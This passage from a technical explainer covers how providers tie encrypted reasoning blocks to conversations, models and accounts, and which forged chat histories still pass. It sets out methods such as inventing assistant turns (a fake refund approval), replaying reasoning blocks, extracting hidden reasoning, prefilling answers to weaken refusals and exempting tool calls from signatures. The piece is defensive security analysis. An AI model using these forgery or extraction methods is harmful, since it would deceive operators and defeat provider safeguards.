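A provider can prevent most reuse of a reasoning block by tying it to the conversation, model and account that produced it. The provider can do this by including the names of the model and account, and a hash of the conversation's earlier content, in the block's associated data.

### A hash of everything before the block

The construction below is only an illustration, not any provider's documented format. Take a conversation in which u₁ and u₂ are the user's messages, r₁ and r₂ the model's reasoning, and a₁ and a₂ its visible answers. After generating r₂, the server hashes the visible conversation before it, together with the system prompt S and the tool descriptions T. It then encrypts r₂ with that hash in the associated data:

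h₂ = hash(S, T, u₁, a₁, u₂)

block₂ = Encrypt(K, IV, r₂; h₂, model, account)

As in the Fernet formula, K is a secret key and IV is a random value. Encryption hides only r₂, and the items after the semicolon are the associated data. The server does not need to store h₂. When the client returns the block, the server recomputes h₂ from whatever precedes the block in the new request. If the client has changed any of that earlier content, the hash differs and decryption fails.

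The server shouldn't require an exact match for the model and account, because Anthropic lets some models read other models' blocks and treats some accounts as linked. It could instead read the model and account names from the block, where the tag protects them from editing, and check them against a list of allowed combinations.

In a shortened version of the shop conversation, the customer asks about the parcel (u₁), and the model reasons (r₁) and answers that it arrives on Friday (a₁). The customer then asks for 400 euros back (u₂), and the model reasons (r₂) and declines (a₂). The client is about to send the whole history, followed by a third message, u₃.

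If the client changes "Friday" to "Monday" in a₁, r₁ still passes, because the server checks it against a hash of S, T and u₁, which are all unchanged. The server checks r₂ against a hash that includes a₁, so r₂ fails. If the client instead changes the refusal in a₂ to an approval, both blocks pass, because neither hash includes a₂.

| What the client changes before sending u₃ | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
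| The system prompt or the tools | Fails | Fails |
| The first question, u₁ | Fails | Fails |
| The first answer, a₁ | Passes | Fails |
| The second question, u₂ | Passes | Fails |
| The second answer, a₂ | Passes | Passes |

These results are inferred from the rule Anthropic documents for its own check. If a client changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, every reasoning block that already follows the change fails. No reasoning block follows a₂ yet. Anthropic also has a separate rule for the latest assistant message, but it covers changes to that message's reasoning blocks, not to the text beside them.

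The forged refund approval is therefore the only edit in the table that the check does not detect. Once the model answers u₃, its new reasoning r₃ is tied to a history containing the false approval, and r₃ would fail the check if someone later restored the true refusal. The check detects changes made to a history after the model has reasoned about it, regardless of whether that history was accurate.

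The same applies to tool results. In the weather example, a client can still report 30 degrees instead of 88 when it first returns the temperature in Paris. Once Claude has reasoned about the figure, the client can't change it without discarding that reasoning.

The illustration leaves r₁ out of h₂ because Anthropic lets clients omit old reasoning blocks outside tool use, as long as they don't remove a block from between two they keep. If h₂ covered r₁, a client that dropped r₁ would also be unable to use r₂. Each block could instead identify the block before it, which would fit Anthropic's rule. The server would check this identifier only if the request contained an earlier block, so it would detect a block missing from the middle but not from the beginning.

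### Anthropic's prefix check

Anthropic calls its system preserved thinking and calls the comparison of earlier content a prefix check. The prefix is the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message. If a request fails the check, the API by default rejects it with a 400 error. The error message includes the position of the failing block and states that the block "is bound to a different conversation". Resending the same request produces the same error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

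That wording is slightly loose, because the check compares content. If a developer copies a conversation into a new session to try a different follow-up question, the old blocks should still pass by Anthropic's rule, because everything before them is the same. A block fails when the content before it changes, even in the session where the model produced it.

Anthropic tells developers that the error message usually ends by identifying what changed, such as the system prompt, the tools list or the first message that differs. A single hash like h₂ could not identify the change, because a mismatch shows only that something changed. Anthropic's servers must have more detailed data to compare, perhaps a separate short hash for each message.

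Developers can set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block` to have the API remove the failing reasoning instead of rejecting the request. Anthropic's September 2026 guide, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, specifies that the API removes the first mismatched block and every reasoning block after it. In the shop example with "Monday" in a₁, Claude would receive r₁ but not r₂. It would also receive the altered answer, since the option removes only reasoning.

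With the option comes a report. The response lists each dropped block in a field called `input_transformations` and gives one of three reasons:

- `prefix_binding_mismatch`, when something before the block has changed
- `model_binding_mismatch`, when the current model may not read the block
- `organization_binding_mismatch`, when the block came from an account that is not linked to the current one

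Anthropic recommends keeping the error in production if only a bug could cause a mismatch. It treats dropping blocks as a temporary fix, since Claude may then generate more output to make up for the lost reasoning. A model or account mismatch never causes an error; the API drops the block without charging for it, whether or not the developer has asked for a report.

Some changes to what the model reads don't trigger the check. Anthropic can shorten a long conversation on its own servers, through compaction or the related context editing feature, and the API can drop blocks. A conversation can also move to a model that can't read the old blocks and later return to the first model, which can use its earlier reasoning again if the client has kept sending the full history. The check must therefore apply to the history that the client sends, because the second model received a different history.

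The definition of an edit also varies by model. Anthropic offers a connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools. If a developer uses the connector without fixing a server's list of tools, the list may change between two requests. This change counts as an edit for reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, but not for reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. A block can therefore fail on the newest model because an outside company added a tool, even though the developer changed nothing.

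### Which models can read a block

Anthropic publishes the combinations for its newest models. Each Mythos model has the same capabilities as the Fable model with the same number, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. The table describes Anthropic's own API, and "older models" means Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families.

| Model | Other models' blocks it can read | Other models that can read its blocks |
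|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Older models | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Older models, Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Older models, Opus 5, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Older models, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All the models above, Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 | None |

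Among the newest models, a more capable model can generally read a less capable one's reasoning, but not the reverse. This prevents the method Panfilov and colleagues used in July, when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribe the reasoning of Opus 4.8. Haiku 5.5 cannot read a reasoning block from Opus 5.5, or even from Opus 5.

In September, Anthropic said that the rule for Fable 5.1 was to preserve a block only for the model that produced it or a newer one. Capability explains the current list of which models can read which blocks better than age alone, since Sonnet 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 but cannot read its blocks. The less capable models also have weaker safeguards.

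The one-way rule also affects ordinary use. When a safety classifier makes Fable 5.2 decline a request, a developer can have another model try it, but none of the permitted substitutes can read Fable 5.2's reasoning. The substitute works only from the visible text and tool calls.

### Which accounts can use a block

Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. The account is the customer's organisation on Anthropic's own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on the version of the service that Google manages. Accounts under the same parent organisation are linked automatically.

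For these models, the limit would stop a forger who copies reasoning about an approved refund from another account into the shop's history. It would also remove a planted block when a stranger resumes a run from a shared transcript. However, the stranger would lose all the genuine reasoning too, and might not notice because the request still succeeds. The limit doesn't help if the forger can get the shop's own chatbot to generate the block, because the block then comes from the right account. The prefix check covers that case, since the block would come back with a different history before it.

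Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are not on the list, but a weaker rule applies to them. The API can leave out a block from another account if that account is "no longer in good standing". Anthropic must therefore be able to tell which account produced a block, even when it allows other accounts to use it.

Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had treated a loss of portability as a fault. On 23 January 2026, reasoning blocks from one cloud platform began to fail on others. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), the public record of the incident, advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms until engineers had a fix. Engineers fixed the problem less than two and a half hours after identifying it. After the fix, blocks from the first eight hours of that day could still cause errors if customers moved them to another platform.

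### Who gets the check, and why

The prefix check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. In September, Anthropic said that for older accounts the API recorded a mismatch but took no action unless the request set the option for handling mismatches. It also said it planned to enforce the check for every account on future models.

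Because of the date, companies whose software runs on their customers' accounts can miss errors in testing. A company that has used Claude for years can see no errors on its own account, while a customer who signed up last week gets one immediately. Anthropic advises such companies to switch the check on during testing.

Enforcement can also depend on which provider serves the request. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, warned its customers that some providers of Fable 5.1 already returned the error and that others could start at any time.

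Anthropic made the change to protect against distillation, according to the title of its announcement. It reports that distillers often work on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. A model trained on the extracted reasoning can gain abilities, for example in cyberattacks, without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic began with new accounts because it found the most distillation-related abuse there. The account limit also hinders distillation, because once Anthropic bans an account, the distiller can no longer easily move a collection of blocks to a new one.

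Anthropic also mentions privacy and cheaper caching in the announcement, but not forged history. Account age is a poor guide to the risk of forgery, because when a website visitor rewrites a chatbot's history, the request comes from the website owner's account. If the owner signed up in 2025 and uses Opus 5.5, the check is off by default, however new or suspicious the visitor is. The limits on models and accounts don't depend on the sign-up date, so they also protect customers who signed up earlier.

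The check also doesn't stop a distiller from keeping the whole history intact and adding a final message that asks Claude to repeat its thoughts. Every block passes, and Claude has the reasoning in its prompt. Anthropic has to rely on other defences against such requests, and several of its recent models may refuse them under a category called `reasoning_extraction`.

### Other remedies that researchers proposed

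Anthropic's present system resembles some of the defences that Panfilov and colleagues recommended in August 2026. They proposed adding a user or conversation identifier to each block and hashing the exact prompt and preceding history into the MAC. The hash is the stronger protection, since a client can copy a conversation identifier along with a block. They warned that such strict binding could invalidate legitimate blocks after compaction or model switching, and that providers might have to redesign both features.

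They suggested that a server reject any block from a different model version, which is stricter than Anthropic's rule. That would stop a weak model from reading a strong model's reasoning, but it would also discard reasoning whenever a customer upgraded. Anthropic's one-way rule keeps the reasoning after an upgrade, but it makes the secrecy of a Haiku 5.5 block depend on five models instead of one.

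The researchers also wanted providers to watch for unusual patterns, such as an account quickly submitting the same block in many unrelated sessions or causing many decryption errors. The provider could then revoke the block or its key. To do this, the server must store a list of what it no longer accepts, but the list can be far smaller than an archive of conversations. Anthropic's rule about accounts in good standing does something similar for a whole account.

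Another proposal was to train models, including the weaker ones, to recognise and refuse requests to transcribe hidden reasoning. Encryption alone cannot prevent this kind of extraction, because whichever model continues the conversation has to receive the reasoning in readable form and could be persuaded to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning at best "semi-hidden" and advise users never to treat it as confidential storage.

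The provider could avoid returning the reasoning to the client in two ways. It could store the reasoning and give the client only a random identifier, which would require more storage and a more complicated API. Or it could delete the reasoning after each answer, as some providers already allow. Deletion leaves nothing to replay or steal, but the model has to redo any earlier reasoning it still needs.

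It is harder to tell what OpenAI and Google changed. The July attacks stopped working against their models too, but the cause could be better refusals, output filters or a new check on the block. OpenAI's API now drops some mismatched reasoning items, which is some evidence of a new check, while Google's published rules do not specify where else a Gemini block can be used.

### OpenAI's organisation check

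OpenAI had tied at least some reasoning blocks to an organisation months before those attacks. In the LiteLLM incident of February 2026, OpenAI's server refused a reasoning item when LiteLLM's software sent a follow-up request to a different account from the first. The error, quoted by Kankute and colleagues, was that the item's "organization_id did not match the target organization".

The failures looked intermittent because a follow-up sometimes reached the right account by luck. If the software chose among N accounts at random, a follow-up would go to the wrong one with probability (N − 1)/N, which is half the time with two accounts and three quarters with four. Kankute and colleagues observed more errors among customers with more accounts.

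The wording of the error also suggests that separate keys for each organisation are not the whole explanation. A server that tried the wrong key could detect only that decryption had failed, so this one must have read an organisation number in the item.

LiteLLM attached a label to each encrypted item naming the account it came from. When the item returned, the software read and removed the label, then sent the request to that account. Requests without reasoning items could still go to any account, whereas limiting a customer to one account would have removed the extra capacity the others provided. The first version missed streamed responses, so some customers kept getting the error until a second fix on 3 March.

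Green's successful replay between OpenAI accounts in May would fit such a check if both accounts belonged to the same organisation. But that can't explain how Panfilov and colleagues decoded GPT blocks in July from other people's published transcripts, which must have come from many organisations.

OpenAI may have relaxed the check between February and May, or applied it only to certain models or services. LiteLLM's example uses Azure accounts, which somewhat supports the second explanation, but no public evidence confirms either one.

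Developers had trouble finding out the rule at the time. In the OpenAI forum thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, one developer asked whether a conversation could move from OpenAI to OpenRouter and then to Azure without losing its reasoning. Another posted one of his own blocks for someone in a different organisation to try, and said nobody had tried it yet. He added that even a successful request might not prove much, because the server could have accepted the block and then ignored it.

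## Conversation history stored by the provider

A provider can store the conversation on its own servers instead of checking what the client sends back. The client then sends only the new message and an identifier, and the server adds the earlier turns. Editing the client's copy does not change what the model reads, but some services still let the client add false messages to the server's copy.

OpenAI's earlier Assistants API kept conversations in objects called threads. The company's newer Responses API, which VentureBeat dates to March 2025, works with or without storage.

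### A follow-up request with and without storage

By default, OpenAI stores every response from this interface under its own ID. To continue from a response, the client puts the ID in a field called `previous_response_id`. In the shop example, when the customer asks for the refund after the Friday answer, the client's request would contain the following:

| Field | Storage off | Storage on |
|---|---|---|
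| `store` | `false` | `true`, or left out |
| `instructions` | The shop's system prompt | The shop's system prompt |
| `tools` | The parcel lookup | The parcel lookup |
| `previous_response_id` | Left out | The ID of the response with the Friday answer |
| `input` | The first question, the encrypted reasoning, the tool call, its result, the Friday answer and the refund request | The refund request |

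Either way, the client sends the system prompt with each request because top-level instructions apply only to the request that supplies them, as OpenAI explains. To make instructions last, a developer can put them in a message with the "developer" role at the start of the conversation, and the server stores that message with the rest.

The model has to process the earlier turns whether the client resends them or sends only an ID, and OpenAI bills for them again either way. Storage mainly saves the client work. The client doesn't have to keep the encrypted reasoning or return every item in the right order, because the server retrieves the reasoning along with the messages.

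Each response gets a new ID that marks a fixed point in the conversation, so the client has to continue from the latest ID to include newer messages. In the OpenAI forum thread *Responses API, append messages to existing conversation*, a developer kept continuing from the same earlier ID and found that newer messages were missing from the conversation.

OpenAI's Conversations API gives each conversation one lasting ID. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the server puts the stored items before the new input, then adds the input and the model's output to the conversation when the response finishes.

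### Google, Anthropic and chat applications

Google's *Interactions API* describes a similar design, in which the client continues a conversation by passing a `previous_interaction_id`. Each stored interaction covers one turn and includes the user's input, the model's thoughts, any tool calls and results, and the final answer. Google also stores interactions by default. Google says that continuing by ID makes it easier to reuse cached work from earlier turns, which lowers the cost.

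Anthropic's main interface is stateless, but its Managed Agents service stores each agent's work in a session. The client sends events, such as a user message, an interruption or a decision to allow a tool call. According to Anthropic, a decision refers to the call by its ID, so it applies to a call the server has already recorded rather than to a description supplied by the client.

In a consumer chat application such as ChatGPT, the provider also writes the client software. Users type messages but do not normally compose the request, so they have no field for writing an assistant turn. A user can still paste an invented conversation into a message, but the model receives it labeled as user text.

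Claude Tag, which lets people use Claude in the workplace chat service Slack, keeps its own record of the work on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic warns that deleting this record does not delete the messages in Slack, which are a separate copy.

### What the client can still change

OpenAI lets a client write assistant messages directly into a stored conversation. The *Create items* endpoint accepts up to 20 items per request, including messages with the role "assistant". As in the stateless interface, OpenAI presumes that the model generated these messages.

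In May 2026, a developer in the forum thread *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item* created an empty conversation, added a handwritten assistant message and asked GPT-4.1 mini what the chatbot's message had been. The model repeated the message word for word. The developers in the thread had an honest purpose, since some chatbots send fixed messages that the model needs to know about. A forger could use the same function to add an approval of the 400-euro refund.

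The stored record labeled the handwritten text `input_text` and the model's real answer `output_text`. However, the same endpoint also accepts items in the output format, so a forger could probably imitate the `output_text` label.

Another developer in the thread added a handwritten assistant message, which the server accepted and listed correctly. After the model's next response, the message was gone from the list, and requesting it by ID returned only a placeholder for an unknown message. The developers did not find the cause. The disappearance looks more like a bug than a defence against forgery, because the first developer's message survived.

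A forger might also want to remove the model's real refusal. OpenAI's *Items* lists operations for creating, deleting, listing and retrieving items, but none for editing them. If the refusal was the latest message, the client can replace it by deleting it and adding an approval at the end. To change an earlier message, the client can create a new conversation and fill it with an altered copy of the old one.

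With response IDs, the forger doesn't need to delete anything. The client can continue from the Friday answer, which came before the customer asked for a refund, and include the refund request and a false approval in the new input. The original branch remains on the server, but the model doesn't receive it.

OpenAI checks whether hidden reasoning still fits the conversation history. On GPT-6.2 and later models, it removes a reasoning item if the client has inserted or edited content before it. Deleting whole items doesn't trigger this check by itself, so a client could delete an earlier answer and keep the reasoning that followed it. The check removes only reasoning, so a false visible message stays in the history.

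A stored conversation can also be incomplete. In *"Conversations" issue with "store": false*, a developer complained that when a request turned storage off, the server left the new turns out of the conversation without returning an error. The user would then have seen an answer that was missing from the model's history.

The three services give the client different amounts of control:

| What the client wants to do | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's Managed Agents |
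|---|---|---|---|
| Add an assistant message | Allowed | Possible with storage off, when the client sends the history | No method in *Session operations* |
| Branch from an earlier point | Allowed | Apparently possible, by using an older ID | No method in *Session operations* |
| Delete history | Single items or more | Whole interactions | Whole sessions |
| Change the system prompt | In any request | In any request | Only by adding system messages, on some models |
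| Change the tools | In any request | In any request | While the session is idle |

Anthropic's *Session operations* describes the strictest of these designs. The system prompt stays fixed throughout the session, so a shop's rule against refunds above 50 euros would remain in place. A client with enough access could still add a system message that contradicts the rule. With OpenAI or Google, a client could leave the rule out of the next request.

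### Access by identifier

When the provider stores the conversation history, it relies on access control rather than the secret key it uses to detect changes to encrypted blocks. It checks that whoever sends a conversation ID has permission to use that conversation. It also relies on its own records being correct, because it has no outside copy to compare them with.

An API key identifies the customer's account. According to Google, a client with an API key and an interaction's ID can retrieve the earlier turns. Someone who steals a key may therefore be able to read old conversations as well as run up charges. On OpenAI's interface, they could also add or delete messages.

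The provider authenticates the shop, but not the shop's customers, who all reach the model through the same account. If the shop's website keeps the conversation ID in each visitor's browser and forwards whatever ID comes back, a visitor who obtains another customer's ID could continue that person's conversation and ask the model what it contains. In the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, storing history with the provider would have prevented visitors from rewriting it, but the plugins would still have needed to check which visitor owned each conversation.

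Conversation IDs are hard to guess. In the examples from *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*, the first eight characters of a conversation's ID give its creation time in hexadecimal, but most of the remaining 40 look random. An ID can still leak through a log, a link or a web page's code, so a developer should not treat it as a password.

OpenAI has a partial safeguard for applications with many users. Developers can label requests with a `safety_identifier` for each end user, and GPT-6.2 and later models won't reuse reasoning if the label has changed. A request passes this check if neither it nor the original request had a label. The check does not cover visible messages.

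The provider's records can also be wrong because of a bug, an intruder or a dishonest employee. A client can detect some changes by keeping its own copy or hashes of the visible messages and comparing them with what the server returns. The developer whose message disappeared found the problem similarly, by listing the conversation before and after the model's response. This comparison doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because the client can't read it.

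### How long the history lasts

The default retention periods vary widely:

| What the provider stores | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI responses | 30 days |
| OpenAI conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| Threads from OpenAI's Assistants API | Until 30 days after the customer deletes them |
| Google interactions | 55 days for paying customers, 1 day for free users |
| Anthropic sessions | No period given in *Session operations* |

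A response attached to an OpenAI conversation is kept for the conversation's longer retention period. It is less clear what happens to an ordinary chain of responses when the oldest pass 30 days while the newest are still available. A developer asked about this in *How long do previous messages in the previous response id last?*, and OpenAI's guide to conversation state does not cover it.

A provider may still keep some data when storage is turned off. OpenAI's *Your data* distinguishes stored conversations from abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

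Customers with zero data retention avoid most of these copies but can't continue from stored responses. OpenAI treats `store` as off for them, even if a request turns it on, so they have to keep the encrypted reasoning and send it back themselves. The Conversations API is not eligible for zero data retention, and OpenAI warns that ineligible features may store content even for customers who have it. These customers could therefore create a lasting record by mistake if they use that API.

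If OpenAI's classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even when the request is stateless and regardless of the customer's retention settings.

A business can also be legally required to delete personal data, for example after a request under the European Union's data protection law. If it uses stored conversations, it has to delete the provider's copy as well as its own, so it needs to know which IDs belong to the person. Google lets a client delete an interaction only if the client knows its ID. When OpenAI introduced the Conversations API, a developer complained in *New: Responses API feature* that the API had no way to list conversations.

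Anthropic lets customers list, archive or delete their sessions. Archiving keeps the history but prevents new events. Deleting a session permanently removes its record and any files it produced, but not files the customer uploaded through the Files API or the contents of memory stores. Customers have to delete personal data in those places separately.

### Lost records and the cost of storage

If the provider loses a stored turn, the client may have nothing to continue from. In *Response's previous_response_id reliable?*, a developer reported that 10–20% of runs of a simple tool-use test failed because the server could not find the previous response. The developer had waited for that response to finish, but it never appeared in OpenAI's logs. In *Stateful Responses API chain IDs not persisting for follow-up requests*, another developer found that follow-up questions consistently failed after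 30 to 60 seconds of inactivity.

These reports come from individual developers, so they don't show how common the failures were or whether they still happen. Another forum member advised going back to an earlier response and continuing from there. For connections that use WebSocket, which keeps a channel open between client and server, OpenAI advises clients to resend the full context if the server can't resolve an ID, which is possible only if the client has kept its own copy of the conversation.

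API Evangelist (2026) raises the broader concern that developers who build workflows around Google's stored interactions depend on Google's endpoint as well as its models. If they held the history themselves, they could send it to another service. Google has encouraged developers to switch by offering some new models and agent features only through the Interactions API.

Storage also costs the provider money, which may be one reason to let clients keep the history. There is little direct evidence for this motive, and Green does not mention it in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. OpenAI and Google both store history by default, so the cost can't be prohibitive, but Google's one-day storage limit for free users suggests that it isn't negligible.

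### Provider-side compaction

A long conversation can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Compaction solves this by replacing older turns with a summary. OpenAI's version combines the two designs, because OpenAI's server writes and encrypts the summary but the client can store it.

The developer sets a token threshold, such as 200,000 in an example from OpenAI. If a request pushes the conversation past it, the server compacts the history, sends the client an encrypted compaction item, removes older material from the model's context and continues with the answer. The item contains important information from the earlier turns and the model's reasoning.

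With storage off, the client includes the compaction item in its next request and can drop everything before it. With storage on, the client sends the new message and the previous response's ID, and the server already has the item. When storage is off, OpenAI retains no data from compaction, so customers with zero data retention can use it too.

The encrypted string in a sample response from OpenAI's *Compact conversation* is probably a Fernet token, the format that Green guessed OpenAI used for reasoning. The string begins with `gAAAAABpM0Yj`, which decodes to Fernet's version byte followed by the number 1764967971. The same number appears in the sample as the response's creation time, in seconds since 1970.

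In the shop example, compaction would put the model's refusal of the refund inside the encrypted summary. If the client then dropped the original messages, it could no longer turn the refusal into an approval by editing plain text, but it could still add a false approval after the compaction item.

A forger could also falsify the history before compaction. OpenAI offers a separate endpoint that compacts whatever conversation the client sends, and OpenAI's guide mentions no check on who wrote the assistant messages. The forger could submit a conversation containing the false approval and receive an encrypted summary of it. The server would later accept the summary because the server had produced it, but a person reviewing the transcript could not read the false approval inside. Panfilov and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they planted reasoning blocks.

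The model will also use information that is not in the compaction item. The separate endpoint returns all the user's messages in readable form alongside the item, so a client could still edit them. If the conversation uses an outside tool server, automatic compaction saves the server's label, but the client has to supply the server's address and credentials again, so it could connect a different server under the same label.

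Other services offer similar features. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a single compaction item that replaces the entire earlier conversation, including the user's messages. AWS says Amazon Bedrock offers automatic summaries for Claude in beta, and recommends them for long conversations and agents because developers have little to build.

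## Which forged histories the checks still accept

A forger who can't alter a model's reasoning can often alter something else in the history. The table below shows how four mechanisms handle eight kinds of forgery. An "encrypted block" is reasoning that the server can authenticate but does not link to a conversation, as at Anthropic and OpenAI when Green tested them in May 2026. "Block tied to context" means Anthropic's prefix check. "Stored history" assumes a service as strict as Anthropic's Managed Agents, which gives the client no documented way to write an assistant message. OpenAI's stored conversations accept assistant messages from the client, so they stop fewer forgeries. "Prefill refusal" is Anthropic's rule against requests that end with an assistant message.

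A mechanism stops a forgery if it keeps the false material from reaching the model, and misses it otherwise. A dagger (†) marks a result inferred from published rules. Documentation or published tests directly support the other results.

| Forgery | Encrypted block | Block tied to context | Stored history | Prefill refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reasoning | Stops | Stops | Stops† | Misses† |
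| Reasoning moved from another conversation | Misses | Stops | Stops† | Misses† |
| Altered earlier answer | Misses | Stops, unless the client gives up the later reasoning | Stops† | Misses† |
| Altered last answer | Misses† | Misses† | Stops† | Misses† |
| Invented assistant turn with no reasoning block | Misses | Misses at the end of the history | Stops† | Misses, if a user message follows† |
| Invented tool result | Misses† | Misses when the client first reports it† | Stops only if the provider runs the tool† | Misses† |
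| False transcript pasted into a user message | Misses† | Misses† | Misses† | Misses† |
| Prefilled answer | Misses† | Misses† | Stops† | Stops |

In tests by Green and by Panfilov and colleagues, encryption alone didn't prevent moved reasoning from being accepted. It also doesn't protect earlier answers, which Anthropic still lets older accounts edit on Opus 5.5 and several other models. Where the prefix check applies, a client can still edit an earlier answer if it drops the reasoning that follows, and it can edit the last answer without dropping any.

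The results for stored history rest on the inference that a client that sends only new messages cannot alter old ones. In November, Anthropic's main interface gained message threads, a beta feature that keeps the conversation on the server between requests (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a client that resumes the next day needs its own copy, which it could presumably alter before starting a new thread.

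### Assistant turns without a reasoning block

The largest gap is assistant turns without a reasoning block. The checks test the reasoning blocks in a request, but they don't require one for every assistant turn. In the shop example, a forger can write a complete assistant message that approves the 400-euro refund and include no reasoning, which leaves the server nothing to verify.

A server can't treat a missing reasoning block as proof of forgery, because many genuine turns lack one. Claude can decide whether a request needs reasoning, and may skip it for a simple question. Developers can switch reasoning off on some models, including Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort settings. Some models also let a developer force a tool call, and the response then starts with the call and contains no reasoning. Even when Claude did reason, the client is allowed to omit the blocks from earlier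 turns, except during tool use.

The prefix check offers limited protection for the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied. If a plugin saves only the visible messages, it never sends any reasoning back. A visitor could then rewrite the whole conversation without causing a mismatch, even on a model that enforces the check for every account.

Anthropic also allows turns that Claude did not write, such as a turn from another provider's model. It advises developers to put that model's turn at the end of the history as ordinary text and tool calls. Once Claude reasons again, the prefix check protects the turn from later edits, and it would protect an invented turn in the same way.

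A forger who inserts a turn further back in the history has to omit the reasoning after it. The omission may make Claude's next answer slower or worse, but it doesn't show Claude that the history has changed.

Even a rule that every turn must contain a reasoning block would not close the gap. A forger could keep the genuine block and rewrite the answer after it. The provider would need to authenticate the answer as well. In the notation used earlier for the prefix check, it could compute

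tag₂ = MAC(K, S, T, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂)

and return the tag with the answer a₂. If the client changed the refusal in a₂ to an approval, the tag would no longer match. The server would also have to reject assistant messages without a tag, or label them as the client's own text. Russinovich and Salem proposed signed histories, along with histories held on the server, as early as March 2025.

Anthropic watermarks the visible output of some models, including Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, with a hidden pattern that identifies AI-generated text. A server could in principle look for this pattern in returned messages. But a match would show only that Claude probably wrote the words, and it could have written them in a different conversation.

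### Gemini's exemption for tool calls it did not make

For Gemini, Google strictly validates signatures only on the current turn's tool calls, so a forger can add an invented text answer anywhere in the history.

Google documents that a developer can skip signature validation for a tool call in the current turn by putting a fixed, published value in its signature field. Google strongly discourages this but accepts it for telling Gemini about a call that the developer's own program made by a fixed rule, or for continuing a conversation that began on a different model, whose tool calls have no Gemini signatures.

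Gemini's signature requirement can't stop a deliberate forger, because the fixed value that exempts a tool call from it is public. In practice, the requirement mainly catches developers who lose a signature by accident, which would otherwise leave Gemini without the reasoning behind its call. A client can use the fixed value to supply a visible tool call, but presumably not to write Gemini's hidden thoughts, because the value contains no encrypted reasoning.

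Google doesn't specify whether a signature covers the arguments of the call it accompanies. In one of Google's samples, the client returns a call with the argument's name changed from `location` to `city` and the signature unchanged, though this is probably an error in the documentation. A forger might also be able to add another call beside a signed one, since only the first of several simultaneous calls has a signature.

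### Refusal of prefilled answers

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) cites an argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. If someone else supplies those tokens, the model may already be past the point where it would have refused, which helps explain why a prefilled answer can weaken its safeguards.

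Encryption cannot prevent prefills, because a prefill comes after all the earlier reasoning and every reasoning block still matches its history. Anthropic rejects requests that contain one on Claude 4.6 and later models, and on Claude Mythos Preview, whether or not reasoning is on. Earlier Claude models allow prefills only when reasoning is off.

The rule appears to apply only to the last message. Databricks, a data platform that also offers Claude, returned an error when a user sent such a request to Opus 4.7. The error, quoted by cormierjohn in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, says that the "conversation must end with a user message". To comply, the Agno agent framework now automatically adds a user message when a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant turn, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI,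 and LiteLLM* (2026).

So the same words can still reach Claude as a finished turn. The refusal still helps, because Claude has to begin a new answer instead of continuing a half-finished sentence. If reasoning is on, Claude can also reconsider before it writes anything visible.

This protection works only if the provider controls the interface. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer writes the token sequence themselves and can start the model's answer however they like.

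### Tool results and pasted transcripts

A client can submit a false tool result, such as the wrong temperature in Paris, without forging an assistant turn. Storing the conversation on the server doesn't prevent this unless the provider runs the tool, because the server records whatever temperature the client reports.

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, cover a different problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks on Mythos 5 through tool results succeeded 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 4.8% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts. The model can learn to ignore an instruction in a tool result, but it has less reason to doubt a plausible temperature or a record of a manager's approval, since it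 called the tool to get that information.

If a customer pasted an invented conversation containing a false approval into the shop's chat, all four mechanisms would accept it, because the customer really did write that message. The user label should give the text less authority than an assistant turn, but the model might still treat it as real. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

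An application can make this worse by copying an uploaded file into the user's message. Anthropic advises developers to put a file in a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. A tool result keeps the file's contents separate from the user's requests but doesn't check whether a transcript in the file is genuine.

### How much forged turns change a model's answers

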